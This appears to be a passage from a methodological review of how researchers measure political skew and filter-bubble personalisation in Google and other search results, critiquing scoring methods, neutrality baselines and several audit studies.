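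Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, describe how they built a newer version that covers about 129,000 websites. They compared the names and locations on Twitter profiles with voter records, and accepted a match only if no one else in that place had the same name. This gave them more than 1.5 million users. They then counted how many different users from each party had shared each website between May 2011 and April 2022. The score is:

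score = (r − d) / (r + d)

Here r is the fraction of the panel's Republicans who shared the website at least once, and d is the same fraction for Democrats. A website that only Republicans share scores +1, and one that only Democrats share scores −1.

Suppose a panel has 100,000 Republicans and 150,000 Democrats, and 1,000 of the Republicans and 3,000 of the Democrats share a certain newspaper. Then r is 1%, d is 2%, and the score is −0.33. Using the raw counts would give −0.5, because the panel has more Democrats. A score can also be converted back into a ratio of sharing rates. CNN's score of −0.13 means that Republicans were about 77% as likely as Democrats to share it.

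Audience scores are attractive mainly because nobody has to judge which content is left-wing or right-wing. But a score of zero means only that equal proportions of the two parties shared a website, not that the website is neutral, as Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) point out in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*.

Even that equality is harder to interpret than it looks, because the Democrats in Yang and colleagues' panel shared more websites than the Republicans did, an average of 74.9 different ones against 54.5. A website that made up the same small part of both parties' sharing would therefore score (54.5 − 74.9) / (54.5 + 74.9), or −0.16. CNN scores slightly to the right of that, so it leans left when measured by how likely each party's members are to share it, but not by how large a part of each party's sharing it makes up.

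Scores for local outlets may partly reflect where the outlets are. The Oklahoma City station News 9 scores +0.30, and Wicked Local, a Massachusetts news site, scores −0.39. People in an outlet's home state do much of the sharing, and Oklahoma votes Republican while Massachusetts votes Democratic. Two local outlets with identical politics could easily get opposite scores.

People who share an article also may not have read it or approve of it. Yang and colleagues count quote tweets as shares, so a Democrat who quotes an article to mock it makes its website look more Democratic.

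### Editorial ratings

Organisations such as Media Bias/Fact Check and AllSides label outlets directly, with categories like "center-left" or "right". Researchers make some arbitrary choices when they convert these labels into numbers. Yang and colleagues, for example, score "center-left" from Media Bias/Fact Check as −0.33 and "left-lean" from AllSides as −0.5, though the two labels mean much the same thing.

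Editorial ratings are meant to describe the outlet rather than its audience, and they can cover outlets that few people share. However, someone has to decide where the centre is, and the ratings are coarse because every outlet in a category gets the same number.

Yang and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to compare their audience scores with seven other scales. The correlation is 1 if two scales put the outlets in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

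| Scale | Outlets in common | Correlation with the audience score |
|---|---|---|
| Audience score from Facebook data | 398 | 0.94 |
| Ideology score from news sharing on Twitter | 179 | 0.93 |
| Audience score from a larger Facebook dataset | 2,480 | 0.92 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 2,986 | 0.77 |
| AllSides | 189 | 0.74 |
| AllSides, ratings by its community | 189 | 0.61 |
| Ratings by paid online workers | 358 | 0.49 |

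Audience scores from different platforms agree closely, so they are measuring something stable. They agree less with direct judgements of the outlets, and least with those made by paid workers. This could be because an outlet's audience is an imperfect guide to its content, or because the workers didn't know many of the outlets, and the correlations alone don't show which.

These correlations also reflect only the order of the outlets. If one scale placed every outlet 0.3 further left than another scale did, the correlation between the two would still be 1. High correlations therefore support the claim that one page is further left than another, but not that a page leans left.

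Advocacy groups often use outlet labels without addressing this problem. NewsBusters' *BUSTED* complains that for one search about Trump, the first American outlet rated "lean right" was the third result on the 14th page. That position depends on which outlets have that label and doesn't reflect the content of the articles above it. Interpreting it as bias also requires some basis for deciding how early a "lean right" outlet should appear.

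### Party phrases in snippets and pages

Instead of scoring the outlet, researchers can score the text. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets*, did this by looking for words and two-word phrases that one party uses much more than the other. They collected speeches and letters by 20 Democratic and 19 Republican politicians, and scored each phrase as:

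phrase score = (p_R − p_D) / (p_R + p_D)

Here p_R is the probability of the phrase in Republican text and p_D its probability in Democratic text. "Death tax" scored +0.98 and "illegal immigrant" +0.86, while "climate crisis" scored −0.91 and "gun safety" −0.85. They kept only the most partisan phrases at each end of the scale, using cut-offs of 10% and 15%.

A text's score is the average score of its phrases. A snippet that contains "death tax" and "gun safety" scores (0.98 − 0.85) / 2, or about +0.07. Hu and colleagues first removed any words in the query, since a search for "death tax" returns pages that use the term whatever their politics.

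In October 2018, researchers ran 88,745 Google queries and compared about 820,000 snippets with the pages they came from. Of the snippets they could score, between 54% and 58% were more partisan than the page, and between 19% and 24% leaned the opposite way. The researchers attribute the greater partisanship to Google's tendency to take snippets from near the top of a page, where journalists often put partisan terms and quotations.

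That may be right, but the method would produce a similar pattern even if Google chose its snippets at random. The average snippet had only one or two party phrases, while the average page had 30 to 52. Suppose a page has 24 phrases that score −0.8 and eight that score +0.8, for an average of −0.4. A snippet with one of these phrases, chosen at random, will score −0.8 three times out of four, which seems to amplify the page's lean, and +0.8 otherwise, which seems to reverse it. Comparing the snippets with random passages of the same length would show how much of the pattern comes from Google's selection.

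Unlike outlet scores, text scores can distinguish between two articles in the same newspaper. But the method could score only 17% to 33% of the pairs, because the rest had no party phrases in the snippet or the page. It also ignores negation and sarcasm, so a conservative article that ridicules talk of a "climate crisis" is scored further to the left.

Hu and colleagues found that their page scores did not correlate strongly with AllSides and other ratings of whole websites. They expected this because the pages a search returns are not a representative sample of a website's pages. If that is the reason, it is a serious problem for website ratings, since auditors use them to describe the pages a search returns. But errors in the page scores would also weaken the correlation.

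### Paid readers

Some researchers pay people to read the results, because people can usually understand sarcasm and quotation. For *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017), Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues had ten online workers read each of 881 tweets from Twitter search results, without seeing who wrote them, and label each one pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral. A tweet's score is the average of its labels, with pro-Republican counted as +1, neutral as 0 and pro-Democratic as −1. If six workers choose pro-Republican, three neutral and one pro-Democratic, the tweet scores (6 − 1) / 10, or +0.5.

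The average can hide disagreement. A tweet that five workers call pro-Republican and five call pro-Democratic scores zero, the same as one that all ten call neutral. The method also takes a lot of work. Scoring 881 tweets took 8,810 judgements, and news articles take far longer to read.

Kulshrestha and colleagues used these ratings to test a less laborious method, which scores a tweet by its author's politics. They estimated those politics from the accounts the author followed. This is much like scoring an article by its outlet and has the same weakness.

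The two methods agreed fairly well on strongly partisan tweets. Republican-leaning authors wrote 75% of the strongly pro-Republican tweets, and Democratic-leaning authors wrote 80% of the strongly pro-Democratic ones. But only 28% of the tweets were strongly partisan. Democratic-leaning authors also wrote 71% of the tweets that workers rated as exactly neutral, and scoring by author would count those tweets as left-leaning.

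In Kulshrestha and colleagues' data, even weakly pro-Republican tweets came from Democratic-leaning authors 56% of the time, probably because Twitter's users as a whole leaned Democratic. This contradicts their statement that weakly partisan and neutral tweets are equally likely to come from either side. Scoring by author can therefore make a collection of fairly neutral material look partisan.

### Counting parties and issues

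A scale from left to right works badly in countries with many parties. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) instead counted which parties the results mentioned. They sent four search engines neutral queries, such as one asking whom to vote for, before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. A language model, with human checks, identified the parties and politicians in each result's headline and web address. The team grouped the European ones into five political families.

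For the United States, they also counted issues, classifying each by whether it mattered more to Republican or Democratic voters in surveys.

Counting mentions of each party works for pages that outlet scores handle badly, such as a Wikipedia article about a party. But it ignores tone, so a headline about a party leader's fraud trial counts the same as an endorsement. Damião and colleagues reply that visibility affects votes regardless of tone. Even if that is true, they have measured how visible each party is, not whether the results favour it.

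Issue counts also depend heavily on how researchers classify a few broad topics. When the team left out the economy, the share of Google's issue results on Republican-preferred topics fell from 83% to 62%. An article about immigration counts toward the Republican share even if it argues for admitting more immigrants.

### Where the methods disagree

Four kinds of result show how far apart the methods can be.

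| Result | Audience score or editorial rating | Party phrases | Paid readers | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative column in a newspaper with a liberal audience | Left | Right, if it uses Republican phrases | Right | Whichever parties it names |
| Neutral wire story that mostly one side shares | Lean of the website that carries it | Near zero, or no score | Neutral | Whichever parties it names |
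| A party's own website | Strongly partisan, if it has a score | Usually strongly partisan | Strongly partisan | Mostly that party |
| Local newspaper that few people share | Often no score | Depends on the article | Depends on the article | Depends on the article |

Scoring by outlet is most worrying for tests of the filter bubble claim when a newspaper runs both conservative and liberal columns. If Google learned to show the conservative columns to conservatives and the liberal ones to liberals, it would be doing the kind of political tailoring that Pariser feared, but an auditor who scored outlets would find no difference between the two groups.

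In *Curation Bubbles* (2025), Green and colleagues argue that partisans on social media share stories that suit their side from a variety of outlets, including ones with a mostly opposing audience. An outlet's score can therefore misrepresent who its individual stories appeal to, especially if the outlet seems moderate. An outlet can score close to zero because both parties share the same articles, or because each party shares different ones.

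These errors in outlet scores may not average out, even over thousands of results, because search engines return articles that match the query rather than a random sample from each outlet. A query in conservative language, for example, may well bring up a newspaper's conservative columns.

If two websites with scores of −0.4 and +0.4 publish the same wire story on unemployment, the same words get opposite scores. Scoring each article by who shares it would not fully solve this. If the figures embarrass a Democratic president, Republicans may do most of the sharing, and a neutral report will get a right-leaning score. That score accurately reflects whom the story pleases, but not how it is written.

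The methods mostly agree on how to score a party's own website, but it is difficult to decide how to use that score. Someone who searches for a party by name probably wants its website, so ranking it first is hardly evidence of skew. A Stanford team that audited searches for election candidates left out campaign websites, social media and encyclopedias because it could not give them meaningful partisan scores, according to Stanford News (2019).

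Leaving such results out is reasonable, but it can remove much of what people see. *Searching for Elected Officials* (Wan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collected 302 million Google results for members of the US House of Representatives. Seven websites accounted for 64.2% of the results, and the most common sources included Twitter and Wikipedia. A study that scored only news outlets would have covered a small part of these results.

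Local newspapers are often missing from datasets of political lean scores because too few people share them. Yang and colleagues combined five lists of American news outlets, most of them local, into one list of 12,905 websites. Only 4,853 of these, or about 38%, were in their dataset. Filling the gaps with zeros would treat outlets as neutral when their lean is unknown. If four results average −0.4 and six have no score, counting the six as zeros gives the page a score of −0.16, which makes it look more moderate than the evidence allows.

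### Scoring a whole page

Once each result has a score, the simplest way to score the page is to average them. But people pay more attention to the top results, so a page with left-leaning links at the top may affect them differently from one with the same links at the bottom. Kulshrestha and colleagues proposed a measure that accounts for rank, and auditors of Google have since adopted it.

The first step is to calculate a running mean, B(r), which is the average score of the first r results. The output bias is the average of all these running means:

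B(r) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_r) / r

output bias = (B(1) + B(2) + … + B(n)) / n

Suppose a page has four results that score −0.5, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.4.

| Rank | Score | Running mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.27 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The plain average of the scores is −0.1, but the average of the running means is −0.34. Reversing the order of the four links would change the average of the running means to +0.16, so the page would lean right instead of left.

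The top result has the most influence because it is part of every running mean. It carries 52% of the weight on a page of four results and 29% on a page of ten, where the last result carries 1%. Kulshrestha and colleagues modelled these weights on average precision, a standard measure of search quality, so the weights may not match how people divide their attention.

The measure also lets researchers ask where the lean comes from. The input bias is the plain average for everything that matches the query, which is what a searcher would see on average if the engine picked results at random. The ranking bias is the difference:

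ranking bias = output bias − input bias

If the four results above are the whole pool, the input bias is −0.1 and the ranking bias is −0.34 − (−0.1), or −0.24. Most of the page's lean then comes from the order of the results.

Kulshrestha and colleagues applied this to Twitter during a week of December 2015 with both a Democratic and a Republican primary debate. They collected the top 20 results for 25 queries every ten minutes, along with more than 8.2 million tweets that matched those queries. They scored each tweet by its author. The table gives the results for four of the queries.

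| Query | Lean of all matching tweets | Lean of the top results | Lean added by ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | −0.55 | −0.71 | −0.16 |
| Hillary Clinton | −0.03 | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Donald Trump | −0.19 | −0.29 | −0.10 |
| Lindsey Graham | −0.07 | +0.45 | +0.52 |

The top Twitter results for Sanders leaned strongly left, but most of that lean was already in the tweets, so someone who saw only the top results might have overestimated the bias Twitter added. For Graham, a Republican senator, the ranking turned a slight lean to the left into a clear lean to the right.

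A search engine can show a large ranking bias without favouring a party. When Kulshrestha and colleagues ranked tweets only by number of retweets, the ranking bias for Graham was +0.45, almost as large as Twitter's own. Popular tweets about Graham mostly came from Republican-leaning authors, so an engine that ranks popular tweets higher will move them up.

Because the scores describe authors, they also don't show whether the results help a candidate. Democratic-leaning authors presumably liked Sanders, but most of their tweets about Trump that Kulshrestha and colleagues quote criticize or ridicule him, so the lean to the left was probably good for Sanders and bad for Trump.

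Auditors can't collect everything on Google that matches a query, so they can't calculate the input bias. They can, however, compare the weighted score with the plain average of the results on the page. Robertson and colleagues did this in 2018 and found that Google's ranking shifted pages somewhat to the right. This comparison measures only the effect of the order of the results that made it onto the page. If Google kept every conservative website off the first page and the remaining ten results all scored −0.4, the two averages would be equal, and the ranking would appear to add no bias.

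Missing scores are a problem here too. Kulshrestha and colleagues suggest ignoring any result without a score and renumbering the rest. If an unscored local newspaper came first on the page above, the output bias would still be −0.34, as if the first left-leaning link were still at the top.

### What counts as neutral

Skew is a departure from a baseline, so researchers have to choose a baseline before they can tell whether a page of results is skewed, even if every result has been scored perfectly. Suppose that six of the ten results for a political query come from left-leaning outlets and four from right-leaning ones. Comparing that page with five common baselines, using invented but plausible figures, leads to quite different conclusions about its skew.

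| Baseline | Left's expected share | Verdict on a page that is 60% left |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | Leans left by 10 points |
| Votes at the last election | 46% | Leans left by 14 points |
| Current polls | 53% | Leans left by 7 points |
| Media supply (all articles on the subject) | 70% | Leans right by 10 points |
| Source quality (articles from reliable outlets) | 60% | No skew |

Equal shares are easy to understand and don't favour parties that are already large. They make most sense when there are two sides of similar size. With more parties, equal shares give a tiny party as much space as the government, and the result depends on how researchers group the parties. Damião and colleagues' five families would each get 20% of the mentions, but splitting one family in two would raise its members' combined share to a third.

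A party's share of the vote in the previous election can serve as the baseline for its share of search results. Vote shares have democratic authority and don't need to be estimated, but they protect the status quo and go out of date. For the 2024 European election, the previous vote was five years old, so a party founded since then would have been entitled to no results.

Polls solve that problem and come closer to what people currently want to read about, but they are less accurate than election results. Also, if search results affect opinion, a party that benefits from skewed results will rise in the polls, which will make the skew seem justified.

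Media supply is the fairest baseline for judging the engine itself, since a search engine can only rank what people have published. The input bias in Kulshrestha and colleagues' measure is one such baseline. But using media supply as the baseline means treating any skew in the media as neutral. Damião and colleagues note that the media in four of the five European countries they studied already gave the radical right more coverage than its electoral strength would suggest. The baseline also depends on which outlets researchers include, and on whether they give a local blog as much weight as a national newspaper.

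Source quality fits a search engine's purpose best, because people want accurate answers more than politically balanced ones. If one side's outlets are less reliable on some subject, a good engine will show them less often. But someone has to rate reliability, and people who distrust the search engine will often distrust the raters too. If the ratings reflected the raters' politics, they would make a biased page of results look fair.

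In practice, the best option is to report several baselines and check whether the conclusion holds for each. Damião and colleagues did this for Google's results before the European election. The radical right's share of mentions exceeded its share of the previous vote by 32 points, its share in the polls by 30 points and its share of media coverage by 17 points. It was overrepresented against all three baselines, though the size of the excess depended heavily on which one was used.

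All five baselines concern fairness to parties, candidates or publishers. Mustafaraj, Lurie and Devine object in *The Case for Voter-Centered Audits of Search Engines During Political Elections* that such audits account for the public only implicitly. A results page could split its links evenly between two candidates and still lack the information voters need.

Tests of the filter bubble claim can avoid much of this dispute because they compare two people's pages. If a conservative's page scores −0.10 and a liberal's scores −0.20, the gap is 0.10 wherever the true centre lies. An auditor still has to subtract the noise from that gap. Outlet scores also won't reflect any tailoring that selects different articles from the same outlets.

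## Whether a searcher's politics and history change results

The second step in the filter bubble argument requires that two people who type the same query get results that differ in line with their politics. Researchers have mostly tested this with volunteers' own browsers and found little sign of political tailoring. The main exception is an audit that used synthetic histories.

### Two papers about 187 Americans

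For *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) recruited 187 people in the United States in the weeks after Donald Trump became president in January 2017. They asked participants about their politics and had them install a browser extension that ran the same searches in an ordinary window and an incognito window at the same time. The extension started with 21 queries, such as "Donald Trump", "republican" and "Russia", then added the four suggestions that Google's autocomplete offered for each, producing 15,337 pairs of results pages.

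An incognito window does not send the cookies that identify a person, but its searches still come from the same computer in the same place. Location, device and time should affect the regular and incognito results equally, so the remaining difference comes from the person's cookies and from noise. Robertson and colleagues measured this difference as one minus rank-biased overlap, with p set at 0.938 so that the weights roughly matched where people click.

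The difference was 19.3% larger for people signed in to a Google account than for people who were not. This figure may understate the effect of signing in, because the extension opened only one incognito window and the team had no duplicate page with which to measure noise. For example, if a signed-out person's two pages differed by 0.150 on average, and 0.100 of this was noise, a signed-in person's pages would differ by 0.179. Subtracting the noise from both leaves 0.050 and 0.079, so personalisation would be 58% greater for the signed-in person.

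Signing out didn't protect everyone. Regular users of Google Docs, Drive or Maps got about as much personalisation signed out as signed in.

The difference between the two windows also depended on the query, and was largest for searches that began from "republican", "moderate" and "China". The many maps in the results for "China" may explain part of that. The difference peaked on January 20, when it was 37.6% higher than on February 17. (The paper dates Trump's inauguration to January 19, but he took office on the 20th, the day of the peak.) Google may have personalised more that day, but news pages were also changing by the minute, so the two windows could easily have caught different versions of the same story. A second incognito window would have distinguished the two explanations.

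Robertson and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans got the same amount of personalisation, but that the amount differed by opinion of Trump. The people with the most personalised pages were near-neutral, having answered −1 or +1 on a scale from −5 to +5. *Google, How Should I Vote?* (2024), a paper on how voters word their searches, cites this as a sign that users' political views may affect results. That seems premature. The scale has 11 points, so each had only about 17 people on average, and the statistical tests treated every pair of pages as a separate observation although each person contributed about 82 of them. A few heavy Google users among the near-neutral people could have produced the whole pattern.

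The result for party is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only the amount of personalisation, not its direction. If Google changed one link in ten for everybody, adding conservative sites for Republicans and liberal sites for Democrats, both parties would get the same amount of personalisation, but the filter bubble claim would still be true.

Testing whether results lean left or right requires scores for the websites, which Robertson and colleagues added in their audit of partisan audience bias later that year. The audit describes recruiting the same number of people, at the same time and in the same way, so it is evidently a second analysis of one sample and not an independent replication. Using audience scores, the team found little evidence for a filter bubble. Lean varied much more visibly with the query, the type of result (such as an answer box) and the position on the page,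 with results near the bottom leaning further left than those near the top. These differences can arise even if every searcher gets the same page.

Both papers provide stronger evidence against a large effect on left-leaning Americans than on conservatives, because only 22% of the participants (about 41 people) had a positive opinion of Trump. His national approval rating averaged 42.3% at the time.

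### The German data donation

Later in 2017, a larger German project asked the public to donate search results before the federal election on September 24. Donors installed a browser plug-in that searched Google and Google News every four hours for the names of seven parties and nine leading politicians. Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018), in *What did you see?*, analysed the last five weeks of results. After cleaning, they had web results from 1,705 people and Google News results from 1,550. They compared the results of every pair of donors whose plug-ins had searched for the same name at the same time.

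| Search | Length of the list | Links that two donors shared, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Google, politicians | About 9 | 7.2 to 8.1 |
| Google, parties | 8 to 9 | 4.7 to 7.0 |
| Google News, politicians | About 20 | 17.3 to 18.3 |
| Google News, parties | 18 to 20 | 14.6 to 18.7 |

The results for parties overlapped less mainly because Google showed people the websites of their local party branches. When Krafft and colleagues removed links that named a city, the number of links that two donors did not share fell from 3.1 to 1.0 for the Greens and from 2.8 to 1.6 for the Social Democrats. For the CSU, the Bavarian conservative party, it fell only from 3.7 to 3.4. The team noticed that the CSU results contained many news articles that varied between donors, but did not establish why.

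The project didn't collect donors' political views, so its data can't directly show whether results follow them, but the data do limit how large the effect could be. If two people searching for a politician share about eight links out of nine, political tailoring can account for at most the one that differs, and that difference also includes any effects of noise and location.

But that ceiling applies only to the average pair, so a small group could be in a complete filter bubble without showing up in the table's figures. If 97% of donors shared eight links with one another and the remaining 3% got pages that overlapped with nobody's, the average over all pairs would still be 7.5 links, within the range that Krafft and colleagues found.

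Krafft and colleagues therefore looked for unusual pages. In the cases they inspected, language seemed to be the explanation. Some donors in Germany got English or Russian pages, and some who searched for "CSU" got results for Colorado State University. The researchers could produce similar pages by changing the language setting in a Google account. They found no donors whose pages gave a drastically different political perspective, but they could have missed some, because they had already discarded every list in which German websites were not the majority, and identifying distinctive groups among the rest took a lot of manual work.

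Cornelius Puschmann examined an earlier part of the same donations, from July 2017, and was less reassured. In *How significant is algorithmic personalization in searches for political parties and candidates?* (2017), a post for the German internet research institute HIIG, he reported that between 1% and 3% of users got very different results. Some of these came from outlets outside the mainstream, such as Epoch Times, Junge Freiheit and the Russian broadcaster RT. Puschmann concluded that filter bubbles "may be very small, but they do seem to exist".

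In a second post for HIIG, Puschmann took the most common results page for each query as a default and tested what made other pages differ from it. Place, language and time mattered far more than anything personal, and being signed in made little difference. But some results pages for "Angela Merkel" remained unexplained, including some that listed a gaming site, a women's magazine and pi-news.net, which Puschmann describes as a conspiracy site. Puschmann attributes these pages to browsing history, but acknowledges that the data didn't include it.

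Unusual outlets in a person's results are poor evidence of tailoring, because many people saw them. In Puschmann's table, Epoch Times appears in one of the four most common result pages for "Angela Merkel". In the data that Krafft and colleagues analysed, Epoch Times and Junge Freiheit were among the ten most frequent sources of Top Stories in searches for the Green politician Katrin Göring-Eckardt. Even the page with pi-news.net had four results from the mainstream magazine Der Spiegel, so anyone who saw it was hardly isolated from mainstream news.

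The remaining outliers could be personalisation or noise. Someone who got an unusual results page at every search for five weeks would be much more likely to be in a filter bubble than someone who got one once. Puschmann could not check whether the same people repeatedly got unusual pages, because the public version of the data did not identify which searches came from the same person.

### Copying out the top results

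Nechushtai, Zamith and Lewis (2023), in *More of the Same?*, asked participants about their politics, which the German project had not done. In May 2019, they paid 1,598 people across the United States to search Google, Google News, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter while signed in, and to paste the first three links into a form. Each person searched for one of four terms, "immigration", "state Republicans", "Trump" or "crime". Everyone with the same term got the task at the same hour on the same day.

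The researchers then listed the websites that reached the most liberals, the most moderates and the most conservatives. They called the results highly homogeneous if at least three of the top four websites were the same for all three groups. All five platforms met this standard for all four terms.

The rule is lenient. Suppose that 90% of liberals and 60% of conservatives see the New York Times, 80% and 50% see the Washington Post, 70% and 40% see CNN, and 20% and 90% see Fox News. The top four outlets are the same in both groups, so the results count as highly homogeneous, although conservatives are more than four times as likely to see Fox News.

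The percentages themselves are more convincing. In Twitter searches for "crime", the third most common source reached between 49.2% and 51.7% of each political group. Google News results varied somewhat more. For "immigration", 93.8% of liberals and 85.2% of conservatives saw the New York Times, a difference in the direction the filter bubble claim predicts. But conservatives made up only 14.5% of the sample, or about 60 people per term, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

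Nechushtai and colleagues found that participants' top results were alike, and conclude that platforms homogenise what people see. But to show that search made people's news more alike, they would have needed to know what the same people read when they weren't searching. They also could not check that participants had signed in, and because they counted websites rather than articles, they would have missed any tailoring of stories within one outlet.

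Other studies of Google News have reached similar conclusions. *Burst of the Filter Bubble?* (Haim, Graefe and Brosius, 2018) used a more tightly controlled experiment to test how personalisation affected the diversity of Google News in Germany. Nechushtai and colleagues count it among the studies that found remarkably similar results for everyone, with large national outlets displacing small and local ones.

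*Google News and machine gatekeepers* describes a smaller test with real accounts, in which 86 people searched for two party leaders and two contested topics and reported the first five stories. The stories varied with location but not with people's political leaning or past news searches, and nine outlets supplied 75% of them. In an earlier American audit, described in Live Science's *Google News Searches Aren't Politically Biased, but They Do Like Mainstream Media*, five national outlets accounted for 49% of the recommendations. When a few outlets supply most of the stories, Google has little room, regardless of what it knows about its users, to show conservatives and liberals different outlets.

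### The contrary result for Google News

*Measuring Political Personalization of Google News Search* (Le, Maragh and colleagues, 2019) found that partisan browsing histories shifted Google News results. The researchers gave fresh browsers opposing political histories and ran the same searches on each. The results tended to favour the side that each history suggested, as Pariser predicted.

The difference between Google News and web search cannot explain the conflict on its own, because the German donors also used Google News and had about 18 of 20 links in common. Google News may still leave more room for tailoring, since dozens of outlets cover the same event and a slight preference could decide which of them appears.

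The histories probably matter more. A synthetic user can spend all its time on one side's pages, whereas a real conservative's political reading is mixed with shopping, work and football. A search engine that responds to browsing might react clearly to the synthetic history and barely to the real one. The 2012 experiments by Hannak and colleagues found no effect from visits to other websites, but they imitated demographic groups, not political ones. Their separate test of news clicks included an account that consistently chose Fox News, but it made those partisan choices on Google's own results pages, not while browsing other sites.

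It is less clear how Google would learn what a browser had read on other websites. It could do so through its advertising and measurement code, which runs on many of them. But Damião and colleagues read Google's published policies as excluding such browsing from search. If Le and colleagues are right, either the policies have changed since 2019, or they don't cover Google News, or Google was using the information indirectly.

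The measures also differ, which may explain most of the apparent contradiction. If a conservative and a liberal each get 20 news results, they might share 18, with the conservative's other two coming from outlets with an audience score of +0.5 and the liberal's from outlets with a score of −0.5. An auditor who counts shared links will report 90% agreement and see no filter bubble. An auditor who averages the scores will find a gap of 0.10 in the expected direction, which will be statistically significant if the pattern repeats across enough searches. Both results would be correct, since the second link in Pariser's chain would hold for these two people, but the third would be weak because 90% of their results were the same.

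An auditor could test which of these differences is responsible by giving synthetic users histories that range from wholly partisan to mostly apolitical and having each user search both Google News and web search. The audit would report both the overlap and the lean of the results for every combination.

*Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search* (2024) found that participants who opposed abortion were more likely to get results from right-leaning news sources, and that people on both sides tended to see titles and snippets in vocabulary that matched their existing attitudes. This also appears to contradict the null results, but the study partly examined how people with different attitudes word their queries. If the two groups typed different words, a search engine that had no information about either could have returned the same pattern, so the study does not isolate the effect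 of who is searching.

### How much a null result can bear

The audits with real participants differ in how hard they looked for an effect, and in places they did not look very hard.

| Audit | Right-leaning participants | Results compared | Signed in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robertson and colleagues | About 41 with a positive view of Trump | Whole main column | Some |
| Krafft and colleagues | Unknown | First page | Some |
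| Nechushtai and colleagues | About 232 conservatives, or 58 per query | Top three | Instructed to, but unchecked |

None of the three studies used duplicate searches to measure noise. Noise can only make pages look more different, which makes a null result more credible in one respect. But it can also hide a small political effect among larger random differences.

The number of conservatives in an audit limits how small an effect it can detect. Replacing one of ten links, from an outlet that scores −0.2 to one that scores +0.4, raises a page's average by 0.06. Suppose people's average page scores normally vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. An audit with 41 Trump supporters and 146 others would then usually detect a gap of 0.025 or more between the groups. It would usually detect the replacement if all the Trump supporters saw it, but could well miss it if only a third did, because the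 gap would then be 0.02.

A person's party also only roughly indicates how partisan their history with Google is. A Republican who searches only for recipes and football scores gives Google no partisan history, and averaging such people with regular Breitbart readers dilutes any effect on the Breitbart readers. None of these audits measured how partisan its participants' browsing had been. Synthetic users avoid that problem, but their histories usually cover only weeks. If Google changes rankings only after a year of consistent behaviour, tests with synthetic users will miss the effect, and averaging real users by party will still dilute it.

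Looking only at the top three results is a further limitation. These are the right results for studying effects on what people read, because people click on them most. But the top of the page was its most stable part in the 2012 experiments, so checking only there can miss tailoring further down.

Together, the null results make it very hard to argue that Google routinely showed most conservatives and most liberals different first pages for the same political query, at least in the 2010s. Even these audits would have found a difference that large. They cannot rule out a change of about one link per page, or a much stronger effect on a few people with unusually partisan habits.

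The three audits in the table also describe an older version of Google search. They collected their results between 2017 and 2019, before Google added AI-written answers to results pages and let users name preferred news sources. In November 2025, Wan and colleagues published an audit of searches for members of Congress, but it used searches from the autumn of 2020 and varied the location of the search, not the searcher's politics or history.

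The 2017 design would now be easier to repeat in one respect, because volunteers of known politics could use Google's "Try without" link to compare personalised and unpersonalised pages in their own accounts. An auditor would only need to add a second unpersonalised search to measure the noise and recruit enough conservatives to detect a small effect.

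## Whether location changes the politics of results

A search engine could show liberals and conservatives different results on average using only their location, because Americans tend to live near people who vote as they do. If Google showed different websites in San Francisco and Oklahoma City, for example, the resulting political difference would be an effect of localisation rather than personalisation.

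How much location matters depends on the query. *Location, Location, Location* (Chloe Kliman-Silver and colleagues, 2015) compared the results of identical searches from different places and found that they varied more for local things than for politics. Among the political searches, politicians' names brought up few local results and political concepts brought up more, according to a summary in *Search engines in polarized media environment* (Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues, 2025). This makes sense because the right answer to a search for "polling station" depends on the town, while "Joe Biden" refers to the same person everywhere.

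Even if location changes only a few links in a political search, those links could all lean the same way.

### 150 synthetic users in 25 cities

*Web Search Personalization during the US 2020 Election* (Matter and Hodler, 2025) tested location and browsing history together. The researchers placed six synthetic users in each of 25 US cities, two with Democratic browsing habits, two with Republican habits and two with neither. The users were active from October 22, 2020 to February 8, 2021, a period that included the election, the Capitol riot and Joe Biden's first weeks as president.

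The users were unusually realistic. Each connected through a home internet address in its city and had its own device fingerprint, a set of technical details that lets websites recognise a browser even without an account. Each day, the partisan users visited three to five of their ten assigned partisan websites and made three to nine partisan searches, such as "gender pay gap" for Democrats and "illegal immigration" for Republicans. None of them signed in to Google.

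Every day, all the users also entered the same election-related queries, which the researchers took from Google's lists of trending searches. The 58 queries included "illegal ballots", "Georgia recount" and "Biden on gun control". The researchers scored each first page from −100 (liberal) to 100 (conservative) by combining five scales of website ideology and giving more weight to higher-ranked results. They classed 11 of the cities as Democratic, seven as Republican and seven as mixed. The table gives the gaps in score from Matter and Hodler's online appendix. In every case, the Republican side saw the more conservative results.

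| Results | Gap between Republican and Democratic cities | Gap between Republican and Democratic users |
|---|---|---|
| All websites | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| All news | 1.77 | 0.31 |
| Local news | 4.31 | 0.09 |
| National news | 0.59 | 0.27 |

The first three gaps between cities are statistically significant, but no gap between users is. For local news, the city mattered nearly fifty times as much as the user's browsing.

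Still, the gap for a whole page was only 0.96 points on a 200-point scale. On a page of eight equally weighted results, replacing a website that scores −20 with one that scores +40 raises the page's score by 7.5 points, so the gap is equivalent to one such replacement on every eighth page. The gap in local news was larger, but only 38% of the pages had local news that the researchers could score.

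Matter and Hodler's "strong evidence" for segregation between locations therefore describes their confidence, not the size of the effect. Even that confidence seems a little high. In a stricter analysis, they scored each search separately and allowed for results for the same query tending to move together. The gaps were nearly as large (0.87 for all websites and 3.72 for local news) but no longer significant at the 5% level. Their margins of error also treat the six users in each city as independent, although those users see much the same local websites, so the study really compares only 25 cities.

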